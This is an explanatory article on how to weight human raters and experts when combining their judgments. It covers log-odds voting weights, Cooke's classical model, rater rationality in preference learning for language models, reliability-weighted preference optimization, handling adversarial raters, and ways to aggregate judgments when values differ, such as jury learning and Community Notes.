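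Some of the formula's assumptions are easy to relax. For example, if 80% of the chatbot's doses are correct, developers can add ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the "yes" side before counting votes. One lay rater's "no" is then not enough to reject a dose, but the expert's is.

Developers can also give a rater different weights for different answers. The Python programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study rejected 49% of incorrect checks and 26% of correct ones, so a verdict of "incorrect" from them should get a weight of ln(0.49/0.26) = 0.63. A verdict of "correct" should get only ln(0.74/0.51) = 0.37.

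The assumption that raters judge independently is harder to relax. If the three lay raters who outvote the expert all used the same chatbot, their votes should count as one, and the expert's judgment should prevail.

### When accuracy is poorly estimated

Small errors in p matter most for the best raters. Going from 95% to 99% accuracy adds as much weight as going from 50% to 84%. A rater who gets every gold question right has an estimated accuracy of 100%, which gives them infinite weight. With ten gold questions, a rater whose true accuracy is 90% will get a perfect score 35% of the time. If two raters with perfect scores disagree, the formula gives no answer.

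Smaller errors in estimating a rater's accuracy also matter. A rater who is right 80% of the time should have a weight of 1.39, but could easily score 72% or 88% on 25 gold questions and get a weight of 0.94 or 1.99 instead. Luck alone could easily make one of two equally good raters count twice as much as the other.

Berend and Kontorovich show that when developers have to estimate accuracy, no rule is best for every group of raters. For small samples they analyse a more cautious weight, p − ½, which cannot exceed 0.5 and works even if each rater has answered only one gold question. The expert then gets 0.4 and each lay rater 0.2, so two lay raters tie with the expert. But the rule can't take full advantage of one outstanding rater.

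They also show that a Bayesian rule, which starts with assumptions about how accurate raters tend to be, is optimal if those assumptions are right. A simple version adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to each person's record. Someone who gets three out of three then has a weight of ln(4/1) = 1.39, and someone who gets ten out of ten has ln(11/1) = 2.40. This removes the infinite weights and gives more credit for a longer record.

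### Cooke's classical model

Weights for yes-or-no answers don't apply when the answer is a quantity. If developers ask clinicians how many of every 1,000 dizzy patients are in danger, a good answer includes a range. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he developed in the late 1980s, weights experts by how well they give such ranges. Nuclear regulators, the World Health Organization and the scientists who monitored a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat have used it.

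Experts first answer calibration questions, which serve the same purpose as gold questions. The analysts know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. One example, from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.) For each question, experts give a median, a low value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

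The analysts then give each expert two scores. One, statistical accuracy, measures whether the true values fall where the expert's percentages imply. Over ten questions, an ideal expert would on average have 0.5 true values below the low value, 4.5 between the low value and the median, 4.5 between the median and the high value, and 0.5 above the high value. The score is the p-value of a test comparing the expert's actual counts with these averages, which is roughly the chance that an ideal expert would do at least as badly. An expert with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 scores 0.83. An overconfident expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.002, because six of the ten true values fell outside a range that should have contained nine.

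Informativeness measures how much more concentrated an expert's estimates are than an even spread of probability over the plausible values. Doubling this score roughly corresponds to halving the width of the 90% range. Without it, experts could do well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. If the accurate expert has an informativeness of 0.5 and the overconfident one has 2, the products are about 0.41 and 0.004, so the accurate expert gets about 100 times the weight. Accuracy usually matters more than informativeness because it varies much more, typically by a factor of 10,000 within a panel of five. The standard versions also set a minimum accuracy score, chosen so that the combined forecast does best on the calibration questions, and give zero weight to experts below it. This often leaves one or two experts with all the weight.

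The model averages the experts' probability distributions instead of the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that lies outside both experts' ranges. Averaging the distributions keeps the probability on 0 to 1 and 10 to 11.

The accuracy score doesn't reward closeness to the truth. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues point out in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that an expert whose median was exactly right on nine of ten questions could fail the test. By convention, a correct answer equal to the median counts as falling just below it, so nine of the ten correct answers would land in the same interval. This almost never happens, but it shows that the model is meant for judging uncertainty, not expertise in general.

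### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Between 2006 and March 2015, analysts completed 33 professional studies with the classical model, on subjects such as arsenic, ice sheets and invasive carp. Panels had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 studies and 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5% level, which a perfectly calibrated expert would fail about 5% of the time.

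Even so, a panel of inaccurate experts can produce a good average, so their failures don't prove that unequal weights are better. Colson and Cooke (2017) compared the two approaches in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. That comparison is biased towards performance weights, because they can give more weight to experts who were lucky on those questions.

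For a fairer test, they used 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and the other 20% to score the forecasts, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000. The combined score was typically 3.36 times as high as with equal weights in the first comparison, but only 1.44 times as high in the second. In a study called San Diego, it was less than half as high as with equal weights.

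Cooke and colleagues found the same pattern in the 49 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of them by giving narrower ranges, but their average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. Whether narrower ranges are worth the lower accuracy depends on what the forecast is for. They may not be for a safety decision, where a range that is too narrow can be more dangerous than one that is too wide.

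The results for single best estimates are more modest. The usual approach, averaging the experts' medians, typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted forecasts and 1.46 times as large as those of forecasts that combined the experts' full distributions with equal weights. By these figures, switching from equal to performance weights reduces errors by a factor of only about 1.13 (1.65 / 1.46). Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking experts about their uncertainty and combining their full distributions.

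Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real experts' answers, and repeated this 1,000 times per study. If the differences were random, real panels should look like shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas chance would produce only two or three such studies. Real and shuffled panels also differed in their best score, worst score and spread of scores by much more than luck would explain, though the researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

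This is good evidence that some experts were consistently better across a set of questions, but it doesn't show that they would still be better a year later. An expert who was tired for a whole session would answer poorly throughout, and shuffling can't distinguish tiredness from a lack of skill.

### The case for equal weights

According to Hemming and colleagues, the main attractions of equal weights are that they need no calibration questions, they work for any kind of answer, and diverse experts' errors tend to cancel out. An equally weighted group usually does at least as well as its median member. Some individuals do better than the group, but age, experience and reputation rarely predict which ones.

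Other critics doubted that performance weights work on new questions. As Colson and Cooke recount, Robert Clemen tested the model in 2008 by removing one calibration question at a time, recalculating the weights and forecasting the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended this test to 28 studies in 2008 and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found no significant difference when they used 40 studies in 2009.

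Cooke replies that the test is biased. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally badly and deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert appears four times as credible and the forecast for heads rises to 68%. When the analyst tests this forecast on the missing tail, it gives that tail only a 32% chance. If the analyst removes a head instead, that head also gets a 32% chance. When each of the ten tosses is left out in turn, the forecasts together give the results about 1% of the probability that the 50% forecast gives them.

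The example shows that removing one question at a time can be unfair to performance weights. It also supports the critics, because a single toss shifted equal weights to a ratio of 4:1. Real weights can be just as unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1.

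Colson and Cooke's second objection is that Lin and Cheng didn't report checking their code against the standard program, and some of their results differ greatly from published ones. Colson and Cooke used code that matches the program exactly. When they added the earlier studies that didn't overlap with theirs, performance weights won in 54 of 73 studies. This test averaged over splits of every size, and a result that lopsided would be very unlikely by chance. The evidence is stronger than what the critics had in 2009, but much of it comes from the model's inventor and his colleagues, who mostly judge forecasts by the model's own scores.

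Hemming and colleagues applied the model to a study they had originally run with equal weights. Fifty-eight experts in eight groups had answered 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and 23 of the experts were statistically accurate. Performance weights made little difference to the groups' accuracy but narrowed their ranges by about 10% of the span of all the experts' answers. The researchers call this improvement modest and say it isn't guaranteed in other cases. They used the same questions to set the weights and test them, so even this gain may be overstated. They also had trouble finding suitable questions whose answers would be available within three to six months.

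Cooke and colleagues accept that performance weighting takes time and requires analysts comfortable with statistics. They argue that writing clear questions takes most of the effort in any study, and that good questions make it easier to find calibration questions.

### When unequal weights are worth the cost

Weights can improve a yes-or-no vote only if they change some of its results. Suppose five raters are right 80%, 80%, 75%, 75% and 70% of the time. Under the best possible weights, the two most reliable raters have a combined weight of 2.77, against 3.04 for the other three. No minority can outvote a majority, so the weighted vote always gives the same verdict as a simple majority. In the simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, votes weighted by reliability were likewise practically indistinguishable from equal ones when no rater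 was worse than chance.

Weights help more when one rater is much better than the rest. For one expert at 90% and four independent lay raters at 70%, an equal vote is right 89.0% of the time and the best weighted vote 91.7%. On 1,000 items, that is about 27 fewer errors. If an expert judgment costs $10 and a lay judgment $1, giving all five raters 50 gold questions costs $700. The weights are worth it if a wrong label costs more than about $26. For 10,000 items of the same kind, the threshold falls to $2.60, because the gold questions cost the same however many labels the raters go on to produce. (Errors in the estimated weights would raise both figures somewhat.)

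Removing the worst raters is often simpler than weighting everyone. Suppose three raters are right 80% of the time and two are guessing. An equal vote of all five is right 82.4% of the time. Without the guessers, it is right 89.6% of the time, and no set of weights can do better. Identifying the guessers takes relatively few gold questions because their accuracy is so much lower. With 25 questions and a pass mark of 17, about 95% of the good raters would pass and about 95% of the guessers would fail. Ranking the good raters against each other would take far more questions and add little.

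Equal weights among the raters who remain are therefore a sensible default. Developers who think finer weights would help can set them using most of the gold questions and test them on the rest. Colson and Cooke suggest a similar check for individual studies: if performance weights outperform equal weights only on the questions used to set them, that is a reason to return to equal weights.

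## Weighting raters when training on preferences

A log-odds weight assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every question. This assumption doesn't suit preference comparisons, because almost anyone can tell a good answer from gibberish, but even a pharmacist may be undecided between two good answers. Researchers who train models on comparisons therefore often use a rationality parameter, β, to describe a rater whose accuracy rises with the difference in quality between the answers.

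### The rationality parameter

β multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

The ordinary formula gives every rater a β of 1. A rater with a β of 0 picks at random, and one with a negative β usually picks the worse output. The table shows how often different raters pick the better output.

| Rater | Reward gap of 0.5 | Reward gap of 2 |
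|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| β = 1 | 62% | 88% |
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| β = −1 | 38% | 12% |

For each pair, β times the reward gap equals the log-odds weight, ln(p/(1 − p)). If a pharmacist picks the better of two answers 95% of the time and a contractor does so 70% of the time on the same pairs, their weights are 2.94 and 0.85, so the pharmacist's β is about 3.5 times the contractor's. Only the ratios between raters' βs matter, because doubling every β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged.

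These differences can change what a reward model learns. In the earlier example of a pharmacist outvoted by three contractors, the model scores the right dose 1.1 below the wrong one if all four raters have the same β. The right dose scores higher if the pharmacist's β is more than three times the contractors'.

With β, the effect of a rater's vote depends on the rewards the model already assigns, so using β differs from multiplying the rater's labels by a constant. Suppose the reward model already puts A ahead of B by 1. Another vote for A moves the rewards slightly less if it comes from a rater with a β of 2 than from a rater with a β of 1, because the formula gave the more reliable rater a higher probability of choosing A. A vote for B from the more reliable rater moves the rewards 2.4 times as much as the same vote from the other rater.

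### The expertise problem

A pharmacist may have a high β when judging dosing and a low one when judging clear wording. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) makes β depend on the pair of outputs as well as the rater. It defines the expertise problem as choosing raters and comparisons well when the training algorithm has no access to these βs.

They simulated four raters, each most reliable in a different part of a task, and used their comparisons to train a simulated two-legged walker and a cart that balances a pole. When they picked raters at random, the walker's average score was 259. Sending each comparison to the rater with the highest β for it raised this to 890. The cart's score rose from 396 to 756, but this is weaker evidence. Its scores varied so much over five runs that the difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error.

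Some comparisons need more expertise than any one rater has. If one answer gives the right dose in confusing words and the other gives the wrong dose clearly, the pharmacist can judge the dose and the patient can judge the clarity, but neither can judge both. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such comparisons by pairing similar behaviours. The walker's score rose from 890 to 950, but the cart's fell from 756 to 580, possibly because very similar pairs give the reward model little information. When they also favoured pairs on which several reward models disagreed, the walker scored 939 and the cart 794. A chatbot developer could likewise show pharmacists pairs of answers that differ mainly in the dose.

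These experiments gave the algorithm every rater's β for every comparison, but no developer knows these values for real people. Developers can instead estimate a separate β for each subject. Liu and colleagues describe newer methods that do this, and others that predict β from a rater's background. Predictions based on background need checking against gold questions.

### What a rater's mistakes reveal

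Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a noisier rater can be more informative than the one with the highest β. If developers know that A is better than B but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 2, they could ask a rater to make the comparison 100 times. A rater with a β of 1 would pick A about 62 times if the gap is 0.5 and 88 times if it is 2. A rater with a β of 10 would pick A about 99 times if the gap is 0.5 and 100 times if it is 2. Even with the smaller gap, this rater has a 51% chance of making no mistakes, and the results would then look the same as if the gap were 2.

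How much someone prefers one option to another can matter as much as which one they prefer. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that recommends conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, and averages 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, and averages 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the student would still rank the three types in the same order, but the second conference would have the higher average, 5.2 to 5.0. A chatbot faces a similar choice between advice that is excellent for most patients but bad for a few and advice that is adequate for everyone.

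Only a moderate amount of noise helps. An answer gives the most information about the size of a gap, as measured by Fisher information, when β times the gap is about 2.4. The rater then picks the better option about 92% of the time. The ideal β is therefore about 1.2 for a gap of 2 and 4.8 for a gap of 0.5.

Barnett and colleagues' algorithm keeps a probability for every possible set of rewards. Before each comparison, it chooses the rater whose answer would most reduce the expected error. They tested it on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 raters whose βs ran from 0 to 4. Over 100 comparisons, it beat always asking the rater with the highest β. It started with high-β raters, who quickly establish which restaurant is better, and moved to noisier ones as its estimates narrowed.

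The advantage of noisier raters disappears in several situations:

- **The direction is still unknown.** A high β is better when the developers have no idea which option is better, or only a vague idea of the gap. It is also better if they need only the order.
- **Nobody knows β.** A rater who picks the better option 62% of the time could have a β of 1 and face a gap of 0.5, or have a β of 0.25 and face a gap of 2. Barnett and colleagues assumed that the βs were known.
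- **The mistakes have another cause.** A contractor who is always right when attentive but guesses on 24% of pairs will be right 88% of the time, whether the gaps are small or huge. A contractor who always prefers smoother wording makes errors that say more about wording than about overall quality.

These are strong conditions, so the finding doesn't justify hiring careless raters. Developers can often just ask a reliable rater how much better one answer is.

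### Weighing information against cost

Expert answers are worth buying only if their extra accuracy justifies their price. If a pharmacist is right 95% of the time and a contractor 70%, the pharmacist's answer shifts the log-odds towards the truth by 2.65 on average and the contractor's by 0.34. One pharmacist's answer therefore provides about as much evidence as the answers of eight contractors whose errors are independent. If a pharmacist costs ten times as much as a contractor, the same money buys more evidence from contractors.

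Active teacher selection, Freedman and colleagues' method, also chooses whether to ask anyone at all. In the conference example, the program can either recommend a conference each day or ask one of three professors to compare two types of paper, in which case the student loses a day's reading. The program simulates possible sequences of actions and takes the step with the highest expected long-run value. Another question is worth asking only if the answer might improve later recommendations enough to make up for the lost day.

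In 20 simulated versions of this problem, active selection earned more than programs that gathered information for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 days and then stopped. That comparison favored active selection because it could ask a professor with a β of 50, while the fixed programs relied on one with a β of 0.01, who would prefer a paper worth 8 to one worth 1 only 52% of the time. A fairer test compared active selection with a version that planned the same way but chose the professor at random. That version earned less and typically failed to identify the best conference.

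The researchers also simulated a vaccine trial in which COVID-19 tests served as the raters: a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a PCR test at $62. Active selection found the best vaccine with relatively few tests. But a program that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone scored slightly higher during the trial, because it had no testing costs. The tests were therefore worth their cost only if someone would use the result after the trial.

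Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of β, such as estimates that track education or cultural background, could lead a system to consult some groups less often. The bias may then be hard to correct, because the system collects little new evidence about the people it rarely asks. They recommend auditing the estimates and limiting how unevenly the system distributes questions.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

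Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) applies rater weights to language models, using labels from real people. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML. It requires several labels per comparison and has four steps:

1. Build an error table for each rater. The rows are the true preference (A, tie or B), the columns are the rater's answer, and the Dawid-Skene method estimates the entries without gold questions.
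2. Score each rater by averaging their chance of a correct answer across the three rows. Someone who is right 60% of the time when A is better, 80% when the outputs are tied and 60% when B is better scores 0.67. Guessing would score 0.33.
3. Infer the most probable true preference for each pair, and drop the pair if this is a tie.
4. Give each remaining pair a weight based on how far the raters agree, and train the model on the weighted pairs.

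The agreement weight ignores raters who called a tie. Let P be the share of the other raters' reliability scores that belongs to those who chose A. Then

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ × (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the scores are evenly split. The researchers usually set λ, which controls how sharply the weight changes, to 1. Four equally reliable raters then produce a weight of 0.88 if they agree, 0.59 if they split three to one and 0.50 if they split evenly. The loss for each pair is

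weight × −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

The weight measures agreement among raters, not the strength of the evidence for the chosen label. Suppose a pharmacist with a score of 0.9 disagrees with three contractors who score 0.5 each. Even if step 3 chooses the pharmacist's label, the pair's weight is only 0.52. The model therefore learns little from the pairs on which an expert corrects lay raters.

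Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on helpfulness labels from two datasets. The first, MultiPref, identifies its 227 raters. The second, HelpSteer2's disagreement collection of 11,824 pairs, doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one rater. They added RGPO to three training methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) and two variants, SimPO and IPO. They compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two automatic benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, without human judges.

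Of the 36 scores, 15 rose significantly, 17 rose by less and 4 fell slightly. All four drops were on Qwen, including one from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard. Ten of the 15 significant gains, including the largest, came with SimPO. But on HelpSteer2, SimPO had made both models much worse than they were before preference training. RGPO recovered only part of that loss, and the original models still did better on five of the six scores.

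The researchers also tested the two parts of RGPO separately, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability-based labels only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the new labels. Agreement weights did almost nothing alone but seemed to help a little when combined with the new labels. This small benefit is uncertain because changing λ moved the length-adjusted score between 36.1% and 39.1% with no clear pattern.

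With the new labels, 29% of MultiPref pairs were ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote. RGPO removed all ties from training, so some of the benefit may come from dropping unclear pairs, which doesn't require reliability scores. Dropping labels that raters had marked as guesses or low-confidence helped less, but it removed only 4% of labels. A better test would use a simple vote count to drop as many pairs as RGPO did.

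Reliability scores also need careful interpretation. On MultiPref they averaged 0.646, and a few raters scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that these raters scored low mainly because they had provided too few labels, so a developer who fired the lowest scorers might mostly fire newcomers.

### When each pair has only one label

RGPO can't measure agreement on a pair that only one person has judged, which was the usual case for InstructGPT. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the model in training as a second opinion. Suppose a rater's labels are right 80% of the time and the model gives the rater's choice a 30% chance of being better. The chance that the label is right is then

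(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

If the model gives the rater's choice only a 10% chance, the estimated probability that the label is correct falls to 31%, and training pushes mostly towards the opposite label. The method raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by up to 7 percentage points, but its theoretical guarantee requires the model's probabilities to be accurate already. If a model favours fluent answers with wrong doses, the same formula could train it against the pharmacist's judgment.

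Even a perfect model couldn't identify every bad label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves that when labels are equally likely to be correct or reversed, and each pair has only one label, any test will misclassify at least 27% of labels if the reward gap is 1 and 12% if it is 2. The paper's method gives each comparison a weight from 1 (trusted) to 0 (reversed). With 10–30% of labels deliberately flipped, it beat ordinary DPO trained on clean labels, so undoing the flips can't explain the whole gain.

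Scores for whole raters draw on more data, but they are still rough. *REALM* (2026), which learns one score per rater without gold questions, ranked the raters correctly in all 15 tests, but its scores were less accurate. Raters with a true score of 0.5 received estimates from 0.33 to 0.82. On a task with two options, like most preference comparisons, the best rater's score was estimated at 0.28 instead of 0.9. Developers can use such rankings to decide whose work to check first, but shouldn't rely on the scores as precise weights.

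Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each rater's share of the loss by how consistently they answer repeated, reworded or reordered questions. This method doesn't require estimating the correct answers, but it would give full weight to a rater who always picks the longer answer.

### Inverting adversarial raters

Developers can reverse a saboteur's answers only if they know who the saboteur is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, January 2026) introduces TriTrust, a method that tries to identify saboteurs during training. It gives each rater a trust value that works like β but can be negative. The method counts a rater's choices as given when trust is positive, ignores them when it is near zero, and inverts them when it is negative.

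Training starts with equal rewards for all outputs and equal trust in all raters, so the majority sets the initial direction of the rewards. Trust in a rater then tends to rise if their choices match the current rewards and fall below zero if their choices consistently oppose those rewards. As with Dawid-Skene, whether the direction is right can't be determined from the labels alone.

The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable simulated raters and one adversarial one, but it never did with one reliable rater and three adversarial ones. When training began with large random rewards instead of equal ones, the success rate with three reliable raters and one adversary fell to 36%.

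The method also helped train simulated robots. On one robot-arm task where one of the four raters was adversarial, it reached about 85% success, while ordinary training stayed near zero. Adversarial raters could be more useful than random ones. With two reliable and two random raters, a walking robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons if the fifth rater was adversarial and 263 if that rater was random. Such advantages had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

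Real saboteurs may be harder to exploit. The contractor who told Cox about sabotaging training didn't always pick the worst output. In the simulations, a rater who switched between honest and reversed answers got trust near zero, so the method gave their answers little weight.

A more serious problem is that the method needs most raters to be reliable. If three contractors consistently prefer smoothly written answers, and those answers usually have the wrong dose, the method could reverse the pharmacist's preferences. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside information to determine which raters' preferences to reverse, and gold questions about doses would provide it.

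### Is there one true preference?

These methods assume that raters share one underlying preference and that disagreement comes from differences in reliability. This assumption is reasonable when raters judge drug doses, but much less so when they judge the length of an answer.

Suppose 70% of raters always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer detailed ones. An ordinary reward model would predict a 70% chance that a rater prefers the short answer, with a reward gap of 0.85. A method with signed trust would give the minority negative trust and count their votes for detailed answers as votes for short ones. All the votes would then favour short answers, and training would push the predicted chance towards 100%. The minority would have less influence than if the votes were unweighted.

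RGPO has a milder version of this problem. Huang and colleagues say the inferred preference summarizes people's judgments and is not necessarily the one correct answer. But they report that pairs with low agreement tend to involve creative writing or subjective advice, while raters agree more on facts and mathematics. Giving divided pairs less weight therefore makes the model learn less about questions on which tastes differ. Calling such pairs ties can also be misleading, since half the raters may strongly prefer A and the other half B.

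Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting a dissenting rater's judgments could override a legitimate minority view. Freedman and colleagues' method does not address differences in values. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should first decide whether they want to estimate the preferences of the average person, a particular group or each individual.

Developers can partly distinguish taste from error by looking at individual raters instead of pooled percentages. If everyone shares a slight preference for short answers, each rater will choose them about 70% of the time over many similar pairs. If tastes are divided, some raters will nearly always choose short answers and others nearly always detailed ones. A rater who nearly always chooses detailed answers and also passes factual gold questions is probably expressing a real preference, and developers shouldn't invert or discount it.

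They can also limit reliability weights to comparisons where one answer is demonstrably better, such as those about dosing.

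## Combining judgments where people's values differ

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a religion, and the developers have to choose between a sharp joke, a gentle joke and a joke on another subject. They ask 100 people, 30 who belong to the religion and 70 who don't, to score each reply from 0 to 10. Everyone within each group gives the same scores. Reliability weights can't settle the choice, because neither group is making a mistake.

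| Reply | Score from each of the 70 | Score from each of the 30 | Average | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp joke | 8 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Gentle joke | 7 | 3 | 5.8 | 3 |
| Joke on another subject | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5 |

A majority vote picks the sharp joke, because 70 people like it best. Averaging picks the gentle joke, because each of the 70 scores it only one point lower than the sharp joke, while each of the 30 scores it three points higher. A rule that protects the worst-off group picks the joke on another subject, since even the less satisfied group gives it a 5. A jury can pick any of the three, depending on whom the developers seat. If a jury of 12 averages its scores, it picks the sharp joke with two members of the religion, the gentle joke with four, and the joke on another subject with six.

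Ordinary RLHF would favor the majority's choice here, because a preference comparison records which reply a rater prefers but not how strongly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the sharp joke gets 140 points, the gentle joke 100 and the other subject 60.

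Averaging accounts for how strongly people feel, but it assumes that a point means the same to everyone. If the 30 had given the sharp joke a 1 instead of a 0, it would have won by 5.9 to 5.8. Protecting the worst-off group gives a result that doesn't depend on that one point, but it ignores the group's size, so the result would be the same if the group had three members instead of 30.

### Jury learning

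Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning so that developers would have to choose explicitly whose views a classifier follows. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each individual rater would label a new item. The researchers used 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 raters. The model combines the text with the rater's background and past labels, much as a film service predicts what a customer will enjoy.
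2. Describe who should fill each seat on the jury, for example six women and six men.
3. Draw many juries that fit the description, predict every juror's score and average the scores within each jury.
4. Take the median of those averages as the verdict.

The model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for everyone, was off by 0.90. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. On 550 comments that ten people had scored, the model's prediction of their average score was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

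Knowing only which groups a rater belonged to reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, which suggests that demographic groups are a crude way to choose jurors. Two women on a jury may disagree with each other more than either disagrees with a man. Drawing many juries shows how much the verdict depends on which women are seated, but the developers still have to choose gender as the relevant characteristic.

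The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. On the joke jury with two members of the religion, replacing two other jurors with members is enough to switch the verdict from the sharp joke to the gentle one. If a verdict is this easy to reverse, developers should have a good reason for the jury they chose.

In the study where moderators designed their own juries, the changed verdicts weren't necessarily better. The moderators designed the juries for a hypothetical platform, and the researchers could use only 16 of the 18.

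### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can build protection for the worst-off group into training itself. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, aims to maximise the satisfaction of whoever is least satisfied. In symbols, it looks for the model behaviour π that achieves

max over π of (min over groups g of the average reward that g gives π)

A model can vary its replies. If it tells the gentle joke 20% of the time and changes the subject the other 80%, each group gets an average of 5.4, which is more than the worst-off group would get from any single reply.

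The result depends on how the developers define the groups. If they had divided the 100 people by age, and each age group had the same 70/30 split on religion, every age group's average would equal the overall average. The method would then pick the gentle joke and give members of the religion no special protection.

### Community Notes and agreement across camps

Community Notes, the system that X uses to decide which user-written corrections to show under posts, favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The original algorithm, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe, predicts each person's rating of each note:

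predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms are:

- μ, the general tendency to rate notes as helpful;
- i_u, how generous rater u is;
- i_n, how helpful note n is after allowing for the other terms;
- f_u and f_n, the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints.

The system infers raters' politics from who tends to agree with whom. When a rater and a note are on the same side, f_u × f_n is positive, so the model predicts a good rating and gives the note little credit for it.

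Suppose 70 equally generous raters sit at +1 and 30 at −1, and μ is 0.2. All 70 on the first side find one note helpful and nobody on the other side does. A second note is helpful to 70% of each side. Both notes have 70% support overall. Leaving aside the penalties in the full method, the first note's values have to satisfy

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

so i_n is 0.3 and f_n is 0.5. For the second note, i_n is 0.5 and f_n is 0. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out X's current rules, under which only the second note could appear:

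- i_n must be at least 0.40, and f_n must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.
- The note must also pass other checks, such as a minimum for helpful ratings minus unhelpful ones.
- X holds a note that qualifies for 30 to 60 minutes before showing it. Its status can change until two weeks after its creation, when X locks it.
- Since November 2025, a second model, the Gaussian scorer, can also publish notes with fewer ratings.

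In this simple case, i_n depends on the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, however large each side is. Using i_n to choose a joke is like giving both sides equal seats on a jury, and the joke on another subject would win.

The full method chooses the values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on μ, i_u and i_n is five times that on the viewpoint terms, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint where it can. By Laprevotte's calculation, the penalty has roughly the effect of adding nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note, so the second note in the example would need 36 ratings for its score to reach 0.40, more than many notes ever get. X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

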